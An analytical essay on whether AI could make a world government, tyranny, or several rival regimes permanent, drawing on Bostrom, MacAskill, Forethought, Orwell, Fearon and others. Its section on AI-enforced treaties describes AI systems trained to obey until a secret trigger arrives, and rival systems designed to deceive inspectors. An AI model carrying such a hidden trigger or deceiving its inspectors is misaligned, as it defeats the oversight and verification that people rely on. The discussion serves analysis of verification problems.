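A falling annual risk isn't always enough to give a world power a chance of lasting for ever. If its leaders have a 95% chance of getting through each of MacAskill's periods, which start at ten years and double in length each time, their annual risk keeps falling, but their chance of surviving every period still shrinks towards zero. They would have a 42% chance of lasting 1.3 million years. To have a chance of lasting for ever, they would need the risk in each period to fall quickly enough that the risks across all periods add up to a finite total.

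Adding a constant natural risk of one in a million a year to the 49% case would cut the chance of lasting a million years to about 18%.

Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons to expect the risk to a dominant institution to fall over time. It could spread the cost of security over time, learn to build more stable AI, and postpone decisions about which values to make permanent. Its rulers would also have a selfish reason to seek stability early. If AGI greatly accelerated technological and social change, a single lifetime might contain as much upheaval as many centuries do now, so even rulers who only wanted to stay in power until they died would need unusually stable institutions. Once they had paid for worldwide enforcement and regular checks on important AI systems, making that stability last longer might be cheap.

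To last indefinitely, a world power would need its risk of ending to keep falling. There is little historical evidence for this pattern. Among the premodern states that Scheffer and colleagues studied, the risk rose with age and then levelled off. A government run by AI might avoid the causes of that rise, but it would still have to do better than any state in their data to keep its risk falling indefinitely.

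### Is the world likely to unite?

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Disasters may add to this trend, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. *More People, Fewer States*, a book on the history of population and empire size, extends 5,000 years of such trends and projects a single world state by 4600.

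The book itself warns that projections are not predictions, and that a hundred years has often been enough to change the number and size of states completely. The United Nations, for example, began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because colonial empires broke up. A trend toward unification can survive an interruption like that, but it gives us little reason to expect the world to unify in any particular century.

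The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further and argues that a world state is inevitable, guessing that it will take about 200 years. His argument, as Jebari and Adler summarise it, rests on the desire of people and states to be recognised as equals with rights of their own. States that recognise one another fight more limited wars and eventually live in peace. Rogue states can still threaten that peace, so the others cooperate to protect it. But any state can leave the arrangement, so recognition remains insecure until a world state can enforce it. Wendt thinks long reversals are possible, but that every other arrangement will eventually break down.

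Wendt's argument is a poor guide to whether a tyranny would last. He holds that people who lack recognition will struggle for it, and that suppressing them takes substantial resources. A world state that treated its citizens as inferiors should therefore be unstable. But AI might greatly reduce the resources needed for suppression. The desire for recognition would then no longer determine whether such a state lasted, and Wendt's reason for calling a world state inevitable would also be weaker.

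Jebari and Adler combine Wendt's theory with others from international relations. Some realists, who explain states' behaviour by their need for security, concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons would lead to either a world empire or the destruction of civilisation. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and the spread of democracy to tie countries together until war becomes practically impossible. As evidence for the liberal view, Jebari and Adler report that trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But most of that rise came before 2008, and 80,000 Hours observes that the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago.

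These theories differ in what they predict. Jebari and Adler look for what they call a world system of governance, meaning global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, have accepted authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation easier. The liberal version is a union of states like the European Union. Daniel Deudney, a realist, wants separate authorities to share control of nuclear weapons so that none can use them alone. Neither arrangement is a global monopoly of power. Members could leave the first, as Britain left the European Union in 2020, and Deudney designed the second to prevent anyone from becoming dominant.

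Jebari and Adler's argument that the risk of human extinction may fall after a dangerous few centuries does not require a monopoly. They claim only that the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, would be survivable, and say their argument may not make a future of a billion years more likely. They note that several of these theorists expect their preferred system to be stable, but no such system has ever existed, so those expectations have had no real test.

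John Mearsheimer, another realist, rejects both routes to unification. He argues that states won't surrender their independence to international institutions because powerful states use those institutions to serve their own interests. He also argues that conquest won't work because armies struggle to cross oceans, an obstacle he calls the "stopping power of water". Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have already made oceans less of a barrier than they were for the British Empire. They are probably right about oceans, but reaching a distant country is not enough to subdue it, especially if it has nuclear weapons. They also rely largely on the liberals to answer his argument about institutions.

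People may also resist unification because they fear its results. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that voters already know too little about national governments and would know even less about a global one, and that nobody could escape its policies by moving elsewhere. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson advises even people who think a world government would do more good than harm to improve methods of government first. He thinks a later and better attempt would be more likely to last. Technology could also strengthen resistance. Bostrom notes that cryptography might make some centrally controlled singletons harder to form, though better surveillance might make others easier.

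Even if unification is likely, it may not be permanent. If a divided world had a 0.5% chance each year of uniting, and a united one had a 0.1% chance of breaking up, the world would be united about 83% of the time in the long run, but each union would last only 1,000 years on average. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. This is correct if the state really is stable, so the argument for permanence depends on the risk of breakup falling towards zero.

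### How likely is a permanent world tyranny?

The few published estimates concern totalitarian rule. Caplan gave the best-known one in his 2008 chapter and repeated it on Econlib the same year. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

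Caplan also gave conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes. His figure drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. This difference is why he warns that uniting the world against other catastrophes could be more dangerous than the catastrophes. The estimates also imply that he gives unification at most a one in five chance, since a higher chance would push his overall figure above 5%. Someone who agreed with Bostrom that unification is more likely than not, and expected it within a thousand years, would have to put the risk above 12% on Caplan's other assumptions.

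The estimate from 80,000 Hours covers roughly the next century and multiplies three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries it;
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

The product is about 0.3%. This isn't directly comparable with Caplan's 5%, because it covers a period ten times shorter and requires the regime to last much longer, for many millennia or forever. 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that permanently controls one large country as stable totalitarianism, while Caplan counts only regimes that rule the world.

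Both figures rest on guesses, and changing the guesses can change the result a lot. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that someone will try to entrench their power once it becomes possible, since rulers have tried to do so throughout history. Raising the second guess from 25% to 75% would triple the result to about 0.9%. Changing the three guesses to 50%, 80% and 25% would make it 10%. 80,000 Hours says it is very unsure of its three original guesses.

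David Althaus, replying to 80,000 Hours on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the third guess. 80,000 Hours thinks success is unlikely partly because it expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus points out that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. But their alliance provoked a larger one that defeated all three, so the example is less worrying than it sounds. Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of the future, but he thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will hold a significant share of it indefinitely and cause suffering on a vast scale.

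None of these estimates covers a milder permanent world government. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that one power or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, but he doesn't say how likely it is to be tyrannical. He also thinks that a dictator who could design his subjects to support him would not need surveillance or terror. The most secure dictatorship might therefore not be totalitarian.

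## Could several rival powers each become permanent?

A regime could escape outside pressure without ruling the world if its rivals could not conquer it and their wealth and ideas could not change it. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill notes that one country could use AGI to enforce a constitution inside its own borders. The arrangement could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Several countries might do this at the same time.

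### Orwell's three superstates

George Orwell, in *1984*, imagined the best-known world of this kind. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia have been at war for twenty-five years, and none of them can win. A book within the novel, supposedly by a dissident named Emmanuel Goldstein, explains why:

- No superstate can conquer another, even with the third one's help. Eurasia has vast distances to protect it, Oceania has two oceans, and Eastasia has a large and industrious population.
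- Each produces almost everything it needs. They fight only over the Arctic and a belt of poorer countries that contains about a fifth of the world's people.
- In the 1950s they dropped hundreds of atomic bombs on industrial centres. Their rulers saw that a few more would end organised society, and with it their own power, so they stopped without any formal agreement.
- Their citizens never meet foreigners. If Oceania annexed France and Germany, it would have to exterminate or absorb about a hundred million people, and contact with them would expose its propaganda.

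The war also helps each government at home. It uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and educated enough to question their rulers, and it keeps party members fearful and obedient. Orwell writes that the superstates "prop one another up". He adds that permanent peace would have much the same effect, because it would also free each government from outside danger. This is hard to reconcile with the war's uses at home, since a government at peace would need another way to use up the goods and keep party members afraid.

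Orwell had sketched this world in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that cheap, simple weapons help ordinary people resist their rulers, while expensive ones favour despotism. Because building the bomb took an enormous industrial effort, he expected two or three great powers to acquire it, tacitly agree not to use it on one another, and rule the world between them. He thought only slow changes in population could upset the balance, and feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

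Orwell was right that nuclear powers would avoid using the bomb on one another. But *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has three superstates, while the Cold War had two sides, as Econlib's commentary on the novel observes, and Cyprus Mail's *On the road to 1984?* points out that only one of them was totalitarian. Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) adds that he did not foresee what would happen when a superstate collapsed. The Soviet Union, whose leaders knew how people lived elsewhere, fell while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

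Orwell's explanation is also partly circular. His rulers can ignore reality because nobody can conquer them, and nobody can conquer them partly because the three powers are evenly matched. They stay evenly matched because all three have stopped making useful discoveries. A government that allowed honest science in a single weapons laboratory might break the balance. The Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and launched the first satellite, which counts against Orwell's claim that scientific thinking can't survive in a strictly regimented society. For the three regimes to last, something would have to stop them from competing or make it safe for each to fall behind.

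### What could stop competition from deciding the future?

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

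Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states agree to avoid those practices and enforce the agreement themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a state ignore what its competitors do and still keep its territory.

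He argues that at least one of them is necessary. Suppose a new practice makes states stronger but life worse. If nobody can ban it, states can't jointly renounce it, and a state that refuses it can't defend itself, the states that adopt it will eventually replace the others or force them to copy it.

This gives a minimum probability for an evolutionary future, which is the product of three chances: that there is no world government, that a world without one has no strong coordination, and that a world with neither has no strong defensive advantage. Assadi gives no estimates, but chances of 50%, 60% and 70% would make the minimum 21%. Getting it below 1% would mean putting all three at about one in five, which requires a lot of confidence about the distant future.

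One objection is that modern states already weaken themselves in many ways without any of these protections. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi replies that their freedom to do so may be temporary. Most countries are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to select the institutions that suit it best. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that the laws of nature probably allow one best way of doing most tasks, so technological progress must eventually slow.

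Technological maturity could therefore either preserve rival regimes or eliminate most of them. MacAskill expects it to make societies more stable, because new inventions could no longer disrupt them. But the same practices would then stay advantageous for thousands of years, long enough for the states that used them to displace all the others. The outcome would depend largely on whether weaker states could defend themselves.

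### How strong would the defence have to be?

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of offence and defence in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms itself for protection often frightens its neighbours, who arm in turn. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The world is safest when defence is easier and everyone can see who is only defending. When attack is easier and defensive weapons look like offensive ones, even peaceful states have reason to strike first.

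Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) later proposed dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of three, an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender. The ratio depends on weapons, geography, nationalism, the size of armies, and how easily a conqueror can use captured resources for the next conquest. AI could make captured resources easier to use, because factories would no longer need willing workers.

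This ratio, *R*, determines how many states could be safe. A state with a share *s* of the world's resources can hold out against everyone else combined if *R* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. Orwell's three equal superstates would need a ratio above two, and ten equal states would need one above nine. At a ratio of three, a state needs more than a quarter of the world's resources, so at most three states could be safe against all the others. Smaller states would survive only as long as their enemies did not combine against them.

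Defenders have had large advantages before, and lost them.

- **Fortifications.** Constantinople's land walls kept out besieging armies for a thousand years, until the Ottomans brought heavy cannon in 1453. European engineers then designed low, thick ramparts that made sieges slow again.
- **Trenches.** Defenders held the Western Front almost still for most of the First World War. In 1940, German tanks and aircraft helped to defeat France in six weeks.
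- **Isolation.** The sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, for as long as farming peoples lacked the ships to reach them. Assadi counts this as a strong defensive advantage, since the islanders could keep a way of life that had lost out almost everywhere else.

Attackers overcame all these defences with new technology, which supports MacAskill's claim that a defensive advantage could become permanent at technological maturity, when there is nothing left to invent. Attackers could no longer develop a new weapon to break the defence, as they did with the cannon and the tank. States would then keep whatever territory they held at that point, so the distribution of resources shortly beforehand would matter enormously.

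But we can't infer from past advantages whether attackers or defenders will be ahead when invention stops. Assadi thinks this is unclear, and MacAskill claims only that advanced technology could give defenders a strong and lasting advantage. Defenders would also have to stay ahead until then. If ten more revolutions in weapons remain, and defenders have an 80% chance of keeping their advantage through each, they have about an 11% chance of keeping it through all ten.

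A state might survive this period by competing as hard as anyone else and pursuing its own values only once it was safe. Assadi thinks people might not be patient enough for this, because they would have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future. A government that spent two centuries rewarding whatever won wars could also find, when it reached safety, that its leaders no longer shared its founders' aims.

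### Why a weakening state may attack

If defence isn't strong enough, rivals could still agree not to fight. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so in principle there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each government knows things about its own strength and determination that its rival doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state can't bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it.

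The problem is worst when power is shifting. A state that expects to weaken has reason to fight now, while it can still win, because its growing rival can't credibly promise to be generous later. Suppose a weakening state, A, and a growing state, B, dispute a province that will yield 100 units of income now and 100 later. If they fight now, A has a 70% chance of winning the province for both periods. If they wait, its chance falls to 20%. War costs each side 20 units whenever it happens.

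A can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 from fighting now. If it waits, a later war would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to A, so B could demand all the later income. Even if B gave up the whole province for the first period, A would receive only 100 in total, so it attacks.

| Outcome | A, the weakening state | B, the growing state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 120 | 40 |
| B gives A everything now and takes everything later | 100 | 100 |
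| Enforced treaty giving A 70% in both periods | 140 | 60 |

Both states do better under the treaty than by fighting. B most prefers the middle outcome, but A won't accept it. In the second period, however, B could break the treaty and take 100 instead of its agreed 30. Unless something prevents that, A will not trust the treaty and will attack anyway.

One possible solution is a deposit. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for countries to secure environmental treaties by placing large sums in escrow, and suggests doing the same for peace treaties. In the example, B would have to deposit more than 70 to make cheating unprofitable. Somebody would also have to hold the deposit where B could not seize it, which is difficult when B is a great power. Cryptographic escrow services might one day hold the deposit without a trusted banker, though their main users at present are criminals.

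### Treaties enforced by AI

AGI could solve the commitment problem more directly by making the treaty physically hard to break. In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In MacAskill's version, each country keeps its own forces, but every military and police AI on both sides must follow the treaty. If B's government ordered its army to seize the province in the second period, the army would refuse.

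A would accept some risk of this failing. If B has a chance *q* of breaking the treaty and taking all the later income, A can expect 140 − 70*q*, which is better than war as long as *q* is below about 29%. An imperfect system could therefore prevent a war, but a permanent peace would need a far more reliable one.

The two governments would have to verify at least four things.

To test an AI system's goals, Finnveden and colleagues would simulate many situations, including crises in which disloyalty would benefit the system. But a builder could train its systems to obey the treaty until they received a secret signal that no tester could produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Inspectors would then have to find the hidden instruction by examining the system's internal workings, or supervise the system whenever it received an unfamiliar input. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution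 willing to spend heavily could probably develop AGI transparent enough for it to inspect. A rival's systems would be harder to check, however, because the rival might have designed them to deceive inspectors.

A treaty that allows perfect inspection of a million military robots is little use if the other side has another million in a hidden factory. Each government would need access to places that could contain such a factory, and that access might reveal military secrets. Assadi gives the example that the United States may find it hard to prove it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack (second-strike capability) without making its forces easier to destroy. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, might help.

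**The inspection equipment.** In 2015 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, helped set a challenge for the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. Contestants wrote software for a device that confirms whether an object is a nuclear warhead. The winning program looked sound but could accept an object with very little nuclear material, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fake warheads. A stricter programming language might have blocked this trick, but people can still misunderstand a program they wrote together.

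AI systems would need repairs and updates, and their goals might drift, so the parties would have to repeat the inspections for as long as they wanted the treaty to last.

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve these problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or rewrite than our brains are for us. Future technology may also help deceivers as much as inspectors.

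Existing cases of cooperation had easier conditions than rival powers would face. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered locations and moving along one place each day. They could enforce this themselves because they could see who was in the wrong place. Countries also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases, a brief, undetected violation could not have let one member conquer the rest.

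A treaty that controlled both armies would also be close to a world government. Assadi says the boundary between the two may be fuzzy, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. The two regimes could still govern their own people differently, but they would depend on the same enforcement software. A serious flaw in it could disarm or bring down both regimes.

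### How reliable must deterrence be?

Without a binding treaty, rivals could rely on the threat of retaliation. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence because an attacker would be destroyed in return, even though no country can stop a large nuclear attack. But deterrence has to work every year, and if it had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

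| Annual chance of failure | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

More rivals mean more relationships that could fail. Three powers form three pairs, while ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 0.1% annual risk of war, the chance of at least one war among ten powers would be about 4.4% a year. The pairs' risks would not be independent, since one war could draw in other countries or frighten them into caution.

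A failure of deterrence might end only some of the regimes involved, or none. Orwell's superstates survived their atomic war. If one nuclear war in four ended a particular government, its risk of ending that way would be a quarter of the risk of war. With a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, that difference would matter over a century, but the government would still have almost no chance of lasting a million years.

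### What does the record since 1945 show?

No two great powers have fought a nuclear war. Before 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so mutual deterrence has a record of about 77 years. That record is good evidence against a very high risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been only about 2%.

The record of 77 years without nuclear war can't distinguish well between lower risks. The chance of such a record is 46% if the annual risk is 1%, 93% if it is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. The record is therefore only twice as likely with a 0.1% risk as with a 1% risk, and only slightly more likely with a 0.01% risk than with a 0.1% risk. Yet a 1% risk would probably bring a nuclear war within a century, while a 0.01% risk would probably allow several thousand years without one.

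Near misses provide some further evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If the lower figure was right, that crisis alone accounts for an average risk of about 0.4% a year over the whole period. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. We can count such incidents as evidence that war came close or that the safeguards worked, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely each was to end in war. There is also a selection effect, because a nuclear war that killed nearly everyone would have left few people to study the record.

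We also can't infer from the peace that deterrence caused it, since trade and the norm against conquest that Fazal describes may also have helped. The risk of nuclear war has probably changed over time. The direct emergency line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis may have reduced it, while AI could increase it by making hidden nuclear forces easier to find.

The Soviet Union is one of several nuclear powers whose regimes ended without foreign conquest. South Africa's apartheid government built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and, under considerable pressure from sanctions and foreign opinion, gave way to majority rule in 1994. In Pakistan, a general overthrew the elected government in 1999, the year after the country's first nuclear tests.

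### When does rivalry preserve regimes?

Military competition changes a regime most when it is dangerous enough to force reform but not to destroy the state. Japan's new rulers abolished their own warrior class under this kind of pressure. Governments that deter one another can face it too, because each has to keep up with the others' weapons and therefore with the science and industry behind them. They might stay in power for centuries and still change so much that their founders would not recognise them.

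Rivalry would keep regimes unchanged only if a regime could safely fall behind its rivals. That would require defence cheap enough for a poor state, an end to technological change, or an enforceable treaty limiting what the strongest states could do. The regimes would also need supporters who stayed loyal after seeing how other people lived. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, ignorance and equal misery keep people loyal, but AI systems with stable goals might make both unnecessary.

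Rivals can agree to protect one another's governments. After 1815 the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia cooperated against revolution, and in 1849 a Russian army helped the Austrian emperor defeat one in Hungary. But nothing bound him to return the favour, and five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria sided with Russia's enemies. A treaty enforced by AGI could have bound him to help Russia in return. Such a treaty could therefore make several unpopular regimes permanent as easily as it could secure peace among democracies.

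Prosperity might make such agreements easier. Assadi cites an argument by Ben Garfinkel that rich people value each extra dollar less, so they have less to gain from taking their neighbours' wealth. The argument might not apply to governments that want security or power more than consumption, or to AI systems whose goals can never be fully met.

A defensive advantage also stops protecting a regime once a rival becomes strong enough. If attackers need three times a defender's resources to win, the defender is safe from a rival with twice its resources but not from one with ten times as many.

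## Would one AI power outgrow its rivals?

Rival regimes can all last only if none becomes strong enough to overwhelm the others. Balance-of-power theorists have traditionally expected that none normally will. They argue that when one state grows dangerous, the rest ally against it or copy whatever made it strong. European history fits this well, since coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

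### How often did states stop a would-be hegemon?

A hegemon is a state strong enough to dominate all the others in its region or in the world. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) used eight case studies of ancient and non-European systems to find out whether Europe was typical. They found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Some systems stayed divided for centuries, but in others one state became a hegemon or absorbed every rival. Their companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), contains the full case studies, which range from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia before 1900.

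Ancient China is the clearest case of rivals failing to stop a rising power. Six large states formed several alliances against Qin, the strongest of the seven, but the alliances kept breaking up, partly because Qin offered their members separate deals. Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. Each of the six would have gained from stopping Qin no matter who fought, so each preferred to leave the fighting to the others. Threatened states were also often slow to copy a rival's reforms, or unsure which neighbour was the greatest danger.

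According to Wohlforth and colleagues, the difficulty of governing conquered land and the arrival of new states from outside the system often limited hegemons more than alliances did. AI could weaken the first limit, because loyal AI officials would make distant provinces easier to run. The second limit is already gone, because no unknown powers remain on Earth.

In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a reviewer of four books on the subject similarly concludes that the evidence rules out the theory's stronger versions. A weak version might hold, in which states respond to one another's power but don't necessarily produce a balance.

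Eight cases are a small sample, and none of these states had nuclear weapons. The winners also did not last. The Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria's capital in 612 BC, and revolts soon ended the Qin dynasty. This record is a good reason to think that one state could come to dominate the world, but it doesn't suggest that the state would stay dominant.

### How could an economic lead compound?

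Most past hegemons grew by conquest, which gave their neighbours a reason to resist. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading AI country could pull ahead through economic growth alone.

Until now, one power has seldom outgrown its rivals. Economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays fixed. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would remain so if both grew at the same rate.

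AI could make leads grow instead. A company whose AI systems can do its programming and experiments will get its next system sooner, and that system will speed up the work again. A larger market can also support more expensive training, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The greatest change would be in labour. Today a country can invest in more factories but can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and good robots, it could build workers too, and use their output to build still more.

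Forethought represents this feedback with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is the strength of the feedback. On this curve, an economy's growth rate is always *k* times its size, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and that *k* is 0.0005.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
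|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 98% |

The larger economy gains little for twenty years and then almost everything in the next thirteen. Soon after year 33 the equation gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the result depends on how fast growth can get before it reaches a limit.

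The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. If growth is limited to 30% a year, the larger economy reaches that limit 17 years earlier, and by the time the smaller one reaches it, the larger produces more than 99% of their combined output. If the limit is 7.5%, the larger economy ends up with only 78%. Forethought likewise thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. It considers doubling times of weeks plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

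### Could the other countries combine?

In this example the two economies don't trade. Countries that trade freely share inputs and inventions, and so grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

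Forethought thinks the United States could reach that point by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share from 25% to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times 25% is more than the whole world produces. The precedent is still generous, because Britain started with a very small share and, on common estimates, peaked at around a tenth of world output.

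The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output, so an alliance could start at once. But it would have to stay together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country doesn't have this problem because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger. The six states that Qin conquered failed to stay united, even though they had a more urgent reason to do so than any modern trading bloc.

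Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country without access to them would have to repeat decades of engineering. Forethought replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader might also use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate terms that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

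This assumes that both sides would lose equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs. Each side would then have 20% of the original world output, and the lead would be gone. A country that was ahead in software but relied on foreigners for machines and minerals could easily lose more than the others.

### Can the leader stop others from copying?

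Copying is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. The leader has to discover each new technology, while its rivals can buy, imitate or steal it. Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States for decades by copying.

During the industrial revolution, Britain tried to stop rivals from copying its technology. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 anyway and helped build a cotton mill in Rhode Island from memory. By the end of the nineteenth century, the American economy was larger than Britain's.

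AI methods may be even easier to copy. When OpenAI announced its model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time to think. Forethought believes the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used similar techniques. If a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers. They can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

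The leader's companies would have strong reasons to help its rivals. AI can design a factory, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad. In Forethought's example, an American AI system shows German workers how to build advanced robots in an existing German factory. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would be in Germany.

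To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales and make its own people and its allies poorer. Forethought thinks a democracy would probably not make that effort against other democracies, though an alliance might make it against authoritarian states. Otherwise, the group most likely to make it is a small one that had seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the government and the economy. The regimes best able to outgrow the world may therefore be the ones most people would least want to become permanent.

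Secrets might become easier to keep as AI takes over research. If a few data centres did the work, very few people would know anything worth stealing. But a government that kept its research secret could still reveal a good deal by selling the products.

In the earlier example, if a little copying keeps the smaller economy two years behind instead of 17, and growth levels off at 30% a year, the larger economy's final share is about 65% instead of more than 99%. Forethought tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying, but it doesn't know whether any country will.

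### What is a lead of four months worth?

People usually measure a lead in AI in months, but the size of the advantage depends on how fast AI is improving. If a follower is *L* months behind and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. If the follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would make the leader 16 times as capable.

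| Lag | Ability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 13 months | 2.1 | 9.5 | 8,192 |

The middle column is closest to the present. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, so a follower four months behind would manage tasks about half as long as the leader's.

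A factor of 16 in task length wouldn't make a country 16 times as rich or as strong militarily. If the lag stays at four months, then in four months the follower will have everything the leader has now. The leader's advantage would last only if the lag grew or if the leader used those months to do something its rivals couldn't later undo.

The lag needn't grow just because AI speeds up research. The leader would speed up first, but the follower would reach the same stage four months later and speed up too. The lag would grow if the follower had the same methods but too few chips to run as many AI researchers.

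### How large are the gaps now?

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by counting back to the last date when no model was clearly better than that day's best open model.

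This standard was generous to open models. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated them many times with resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models.

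In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier American models. On 70 short tasks, they matched models released four and five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

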